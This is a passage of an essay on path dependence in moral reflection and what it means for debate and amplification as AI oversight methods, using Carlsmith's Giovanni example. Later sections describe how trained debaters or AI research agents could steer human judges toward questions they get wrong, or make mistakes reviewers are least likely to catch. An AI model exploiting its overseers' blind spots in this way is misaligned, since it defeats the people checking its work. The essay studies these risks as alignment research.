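Carlsmith's Giovanni is such a case. He finds three claims plausible:

- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two situations.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. Suppose Giovanni can afford a suit and asks whether he may buy it. Alice argues that Giovanni must donate the money, and Bob argues that Giovanni may buy the suit.

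Alice starts with the drowning child, and Giovanni agrees that letting the child drown would be wrong. She asks whether it matters morally that another child, whom he could help by donating, is far away. He says it doesn't, so he has to conclude that he must donate. Bob also starts with the drowning child, but then asks whether everyone who buys a good suit does something wrong. Giovanni says no, so he has to conclude that there is a morally relevant difference between the two children's cases, and that he may buy the suit.

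This is path dependence as List models it, with each answer limiting the later ones. Giovanni gives up whichever claim he considers last:

| Claim he considers last | What he concludes |
|---|---|
| Buying the suit is permissible | He must donate |
| There is no relevant difference | He may buy the suit, because the situations differ |
| Letting the child drown is wrong | He may buy the suit, and may also let a child drown to save one |

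Carlsmith adds that Giovanni, if he had to give up one claim, would give up the claim that there is no difference. That detail gives reflection a single outcome, and Alice's path leads away from it. Without it, there may be nothing about Giovanni that determines which claim he should give up. People disagree about path dependence partly because they disagree about how often real cases include a fact like this.

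### Path dependence as error

On the strictest view, a good stand-in for reflection gives the same answer whichever path it takes, and its designers should remove any variation. Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate, offers a way to make this precise by treating debate and amplification as shortcuts for a computation too large to carry out, one that follows every branch of the argument instead of only those the debaters choose. Safety then depends on whether all slightly altered versions of the full computation are safe, and whether training AI systems for debate produces one of those versions.

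Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build both questions into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The full computation, M, splits a question into subclaims in every possible way, follows each subclaim as far as it goes, and asks a simulated human judge about everything at the end. The argument requires that the trained system's answers match those of a slightly perturbed M, and that for most tasks every slightly perturbed M gives true answers.

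Path dependence can cause failure at either stage. The debaters may follow a branch whose verdict differs from the full computation's. The full computation may also contain conflicting branches, as it would for Giovanni, and so need a rule for choosing between them. If a small change to that rule reverses the answer, some perturbations of M are wrong even if the debaters imitate M perfectly. Irving notes that systematic human bias can undermine the first condition before the second becomes relevant.

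The safety case therefore requires limits on the judges' systematic error and on the error of the model that simulates them. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training. If a judge favors whichever argument comes first, the resulting errors are closer to random when a coin toss sets the order, but systematic when the order correlates with which side is honest.

Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring human error in trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare the verdicts with known answers, though judges who do well there may do worse elsewhere. In fields without known answers, researchers could check only whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether judges show familiar biases. Their sketch doesn't establish how low the error has to be, and it offers no evidence yet that M is stable. It also excludes questions that involve value judgments, so it wouldn't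 apply to Giovanni's question.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, shows how a protocol might tolerate some systematic error. It assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, and that no one knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to any set of questions making up at most ε of the distribution. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any overwriting Bob is allowed.

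This would stop a claim from winning because of a few order-sensitive answers, but in Giovanni's case it could stop every claim from winning. Alice's case for donating fails if Bob overwrites Giovanni's view that there is no relevant difference. A case for buying the suit also fails if it relies on Giovanni's view that buying is permissible and Bob overwrites that view. The protocol would then remove the variation by establishing neither verdict.

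A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure ε without a source of correct answers. The reply was that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes check the judge. Developers could also raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it a little, though the reply conceded that this "isn't amazing". Path dependence helps somewhat by giving a lower bound on the error rate. When the verdict on a yes-or-no question with a right answer flips between the two orders, exactly one of the verdicts is wrong, so the error rate is at least half the flip rate if both orders are equally common. Gemma with correct beliefs had a flip rate of at least 65.5%, so its error rate was at least about 33%. Errors that stay the same in both orders would add to this.

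The commenter also pointed out that a small share of all questions can include every question that matters to one debate. If ε is 1% and the distribution covers a million equally likely questions, Bob may overwrite 10,000 answers. If he chooses them after he learns the topic, he can overwrite all 50 answers that a debate depends on.

A more basic objection, for questions about values, is that calling a verdict an error assumes there is a correct one. A developer could make Giovanni's verdict consistent by always asking about the drowning child first and the suit last. Every run would then end with the verdict that he should donate, but only because the developer had chosen the path for him.

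### Path dependence as information

Carlsmith's essay gives a reason to think that reflection itself could end in more than one place. It examines idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would value it after some process of idealization, such as learning all the relevant facts. The "because" means that, on this view, idealized reflection doesn't detect values that exist independently of it, so nobody can choose between two reflective processes by checking which is more accurate.

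Carlsmith argues that the order of reflection could matter a great deal. Two people who eventually learn everything might still end up with very different values because one read a certain novel before having a certain experience and the other read it afterward. Ordinary life is path-dependent too. In Carlsmith's example, someone falls in love with a trainee doctor who likes Stoic philosophy and cryptocurrency, follows her to Delaware, and ends up reading Seneca and making libertarian friends.

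More information may not remove the dependence. If Giovanni's present knowledge doesn't tell him which of his three claims to give up, complete knowledge may not either, since the conflict among them isn't about a fact he lacks. His own views about how to reflect may not help either. Carlsmith imagines someone whose preferred method of reflection depends on the weather, on breakfast, or on which books he read in what order, and whose opinion about which of those methods is best depends on such things too. Asking what method he would choose after reflection is circular, and nearly any process, including brainwashing, can produce a person who endorses it.

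Reflection also has no obvious stopping point. Carlsmith considers defining a person's values as what ten copies of them would conclude after a thousand years, with further copies checking every step, and asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years. The same question applies to HCH, because someone has to decide how long each copy thinks and how many levels the tree has.

Carlsmith's essay has an implication for debate, though debate isn't its subject. If Giovanni's reflection could end with either verdict, a procedure that always gave the verdict "donate" would misrepresent his values by presenting one possible outcome as the only one. It would be more accurate to tell him that his commitments conflict and what he would give up by resolving the conflict each way.

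*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* allows for this kind of answer. Irving and Askell expect disagreements between people and cultures to persist even at reflective equilibrium. They would count an AI system as aligned if it identifies where it is uncertain and chooses actions that are reasonable however the uncertainty resolves. If no such action exists, they think inaction or further deliberation is usually a safe fallback, though not for a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve left or right. Delay is also a limited fallback in Giovanni's case. He can put off buying the suit with little harm, but if he also puts off donating, the child doesn't get the money, which is the outcome Alice says would be wrong.

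The main problem with treating flips as information is that a judge may flip for reasons unrelated to reflection. Gemma flipped often on questions with right answers, so it would probably also flip on many questions about values, including ones on which careful reflection would always reach the same conclusion.

A criterion that Carlsmith discusses and credits to Carl Shulman can distinguish the cases. If something would have persuaded a person regardless of its content, that counts against its legitimacy as an influence. A preference for whichever argument comes first is a clear example. Giovanni's flips are different because they depend on what the three claims mean and how they conflict, so replacing one claim with an unrelated one would remove the effect.

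Carlsmith acknowledges that this criterion can't settle every case. People become attached to the town they grow up in, yet few would call that manipulation. Conversely, he imagines a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists through its content, without falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist may consider it brainwashing before reading it, but would consider it insight afterwards.

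### Accepting any verdict that is good enough

Several endpoints may be tolerable if none of them is bad. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) deliberately set a low bar of this kind. Indirect normativity means giving an AI system the goal of doing whatever some process of reflection would recommend, without first working out what that is. Christiano claimed that his version was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

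His defense of HCH as a precise account of a person's enlightened judgment is similarly modest. He hoped that, in the best case, practical versions of HCH would be aligned with that judgment, at least if the person was suitably prudent and wise, but he thought it unclear whether they would be. This defense is stronger than it may sound, because nobody can say exactly what the alternative, having Hannah think for 10,000 years, would mean, and she could go badly wrong over that time even without copies to mislead her.

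How good a verdict has to be depends on its use. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano compares asking how good a person would judge a whole possible world to be after idealized reflection with asking the same about a single action. Judging whole worlds might require long thought that changed people greatly, but actions are "close to home". He thinks a process of reflection needs to be much better to control the entire future than to assess only the consequences of today's actions. Different paths of reflection might therefore lead Giovanni to very different moral theories but give him the same advice about most of what he does this week.

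*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, though another writer compiled it, quotes a related argument. Even a wrong interpretation of human preferences, if it is anywhere near the right one, would lead an AI system to ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and this behavior would help correct the remaining mistakes. Carlsmith similarly says that his possible idealized selves may disagree about a great deal, but no remotely plausible one wants to torture cats or devote everything to eating bricks.

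For Giovanni, the verdicts that he must donate and that he may buy the suit could both be good enough. But if he considers the drowning child last, he ends up believing that he may let a child drown to save his clothes, so not every reachable verdict is acceptable. A developer could rule out paths that end this way, but would have to decide in advance that the conclusion is unacceptable. That decision requires some of the moral judgment that the procedure was supposed to supply.

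But it doesn't require all of it. Most people can reject that conclusion without knowing how much they should give to charity. Christiano's low bar is useful because recognizing a terrible verdict is often easier than identifying the best one.

A more serious problem is that individually acceptable verdicts can add up to an unacceptable result. Twenty successive choices between two acceptable options give 40 options to check but more than a million possible combinations. List's three ministers had this problem with their spending increases.

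A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, apparently Christiano, suggested that reflection could proceed in "baby steps", each of which ratifies the next. The commenter also warned that early steps can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires, much as they can shift power within a group. In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that people thinking about AI risk increasingly distrust even humans to reshape the universe according to the values they would hold on reflection. The case for tolerating path dependence is therefore strongest when a verdict affects a limited decision that people can later reverse.

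### When an interested party chooses the path

Even if both of Giovanni's verdicts are acceptable, either Alice or Bob can get the one they want by choosing the order of the questions, without lying to him or using a bad argument. A chair who sets an agenda has the same power. Giovanni's reflection could have reached the resulting verdict, but the verdict depends more on who chose the order than on what he values. On this view, it can't stand in for his reflection.

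Training can have the same effect even if the chooser doesn't intend to manipulate anyone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization pressure pushes the mistakes of AI research agents towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* warns that trained debaters might similarly steer the judge towards an "alien distribution" of questions that people rarely face, many of which the judge gets wrong.

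Suppose a judge is wrong about 10,000 out of a million ordinary questions, or 1%. If debaters learn which questions these are, they could end 1,000 debates on them, and the judge would be wrong every time. The assumption that people are right about 99% of ordinary questions would still be true. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they can't learn from this which answers are wrong.

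*Paul's research agenda FAQ* considers a version without an adversary. An operator may approve of every way an AI assistant thinks, yet that approval may leave "free variables" that can lead the operator to almost any conclusion, even to becoming a suicide bomber. The FAQ calls this potentially severe but not a dealbreaker. It replies that a very capable human assistant could have the same effect, which Christiano's agenda doesn't aim to prevent, and that more rational people can be led to fewer conclusions. The second reply would help Giovanni only if he were rational in a demanding sense, because he already reasons validly at every step and only resolving the conflict among his starting beliefs would protect him.

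Defenders of debate can answer that both sides have some control over the path. If Alice tries to finish before Giovanni thinks about ordinary shopping, Bob can bring it up. Giovanni would then see all three claims together and could decide openly which to give up. Courts also rely on interested parties to choose what to argue, and much of human reflection does the same less formally.

This answer depends on the rules and the judge. The rules must let Bob present the rival path, but neither prover-estimator debate nor the newer protocol based on sensitivity lets him offer a full alternative decomposition. Giovanni must also be willing to reconsider what he has already accepted. Irving and Askell suggest, only as an intuition, that debate may correct the biases of judges above some threshold of ability and magnify those of judges below it. If the judge is below the threshold, a second interested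 party might just compete to exploit the same weakness. In basic amplification, nobody has the job of proposing a rival path, so the objection is stronger there when a model with a stake in the answer chooses the subquestions.

### Averaging over paths

Someone who accepts that no single path is authoritative might try to average over all of them. Researchers do this to cancel order effects in experiments, and for a factual question it can also improve the answer if different paths make different mistakes. It helps much less if they share mistakes. If the errors on any two paths have a correlation of 0.2, the average of n paths is as precise as the average of

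n / (1 + 0.2(n − 1))

independent ones. That is 4.8 for 100 paths, and it never exceeds five however many paths there are. An error that occurs on every path remains in full. The post version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that existing protocols, including debate, lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

For Giovanni's question, it isn't clear which orders to average over. He can consider the three claims in six orders. Two lead to the verdict that he must donate and four to the verdict that he may buy the suit, so weighting the orders equally gives donating a weight of one third. But two of the four that lead to buying also lead to the verdict that he may let the child drown. Leaving those two out raises the weight of donating to one half.

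The weights also depend on how someone counts the claims. "There is no relevant difference" could be split into two claims, that distance doesn't matter and that the number of other people who could help doesn't matter. There are then 24 possible orders. Giovanni still gives up whichever claim comes last, so only six orders end with donating. The weight of donating falls from one third to one quarter, although his values haven't changed.

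Weighting each path by how likely Giovanni is to follow it would let chance events, such as the weather or what he ate for breakfast, influence the verdict. He could choose the weights himself, but his choice might also depend on the path. Carlsmith makes the same objection to averaging, voting or bargaining among possible idealized selves, since each needs rules that the selves may not agree on. Still, people who can't agree on a voting system may all reject one under which everyone loses badly, and Carlsmith doesn't conclude that all rules are equally good.

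Even if people agree on how to weight the paths, the average can be a verdict that no path supports. Suppose the suit and saving the child each cost $3,000. Every path ends in the verdict either that Giovanni must give the full amount or that he may keep it. If donating gets one-third of the weight, the average would have him give $1,000, which is too little to save the child and leaves him unable to buy the suit.

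Majority voting on each claim does no better, because it returns Giovanni to the contradiction he started with. He accepts each of the three claims in four of the six orders, so the majority accepts all three, even though he never accepts all three at the end of any single order. Voting only on the final verdict avoids the contradiction and favors buying the suit by four to two. But two of those four orders reach that verdict by concluding that he may let a child drown, and without them the vote is tied.

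Carlsmith's own response is that these hypothetical selves are possible advisers. Nobody has to treat any of them as the final authority on what they value, and each person must still choose how far to follow them. Giovanni can make that choice if a procedure shows him where the different orders lead, but not if a developer has already made it for him by training an AI system on a single verdict.
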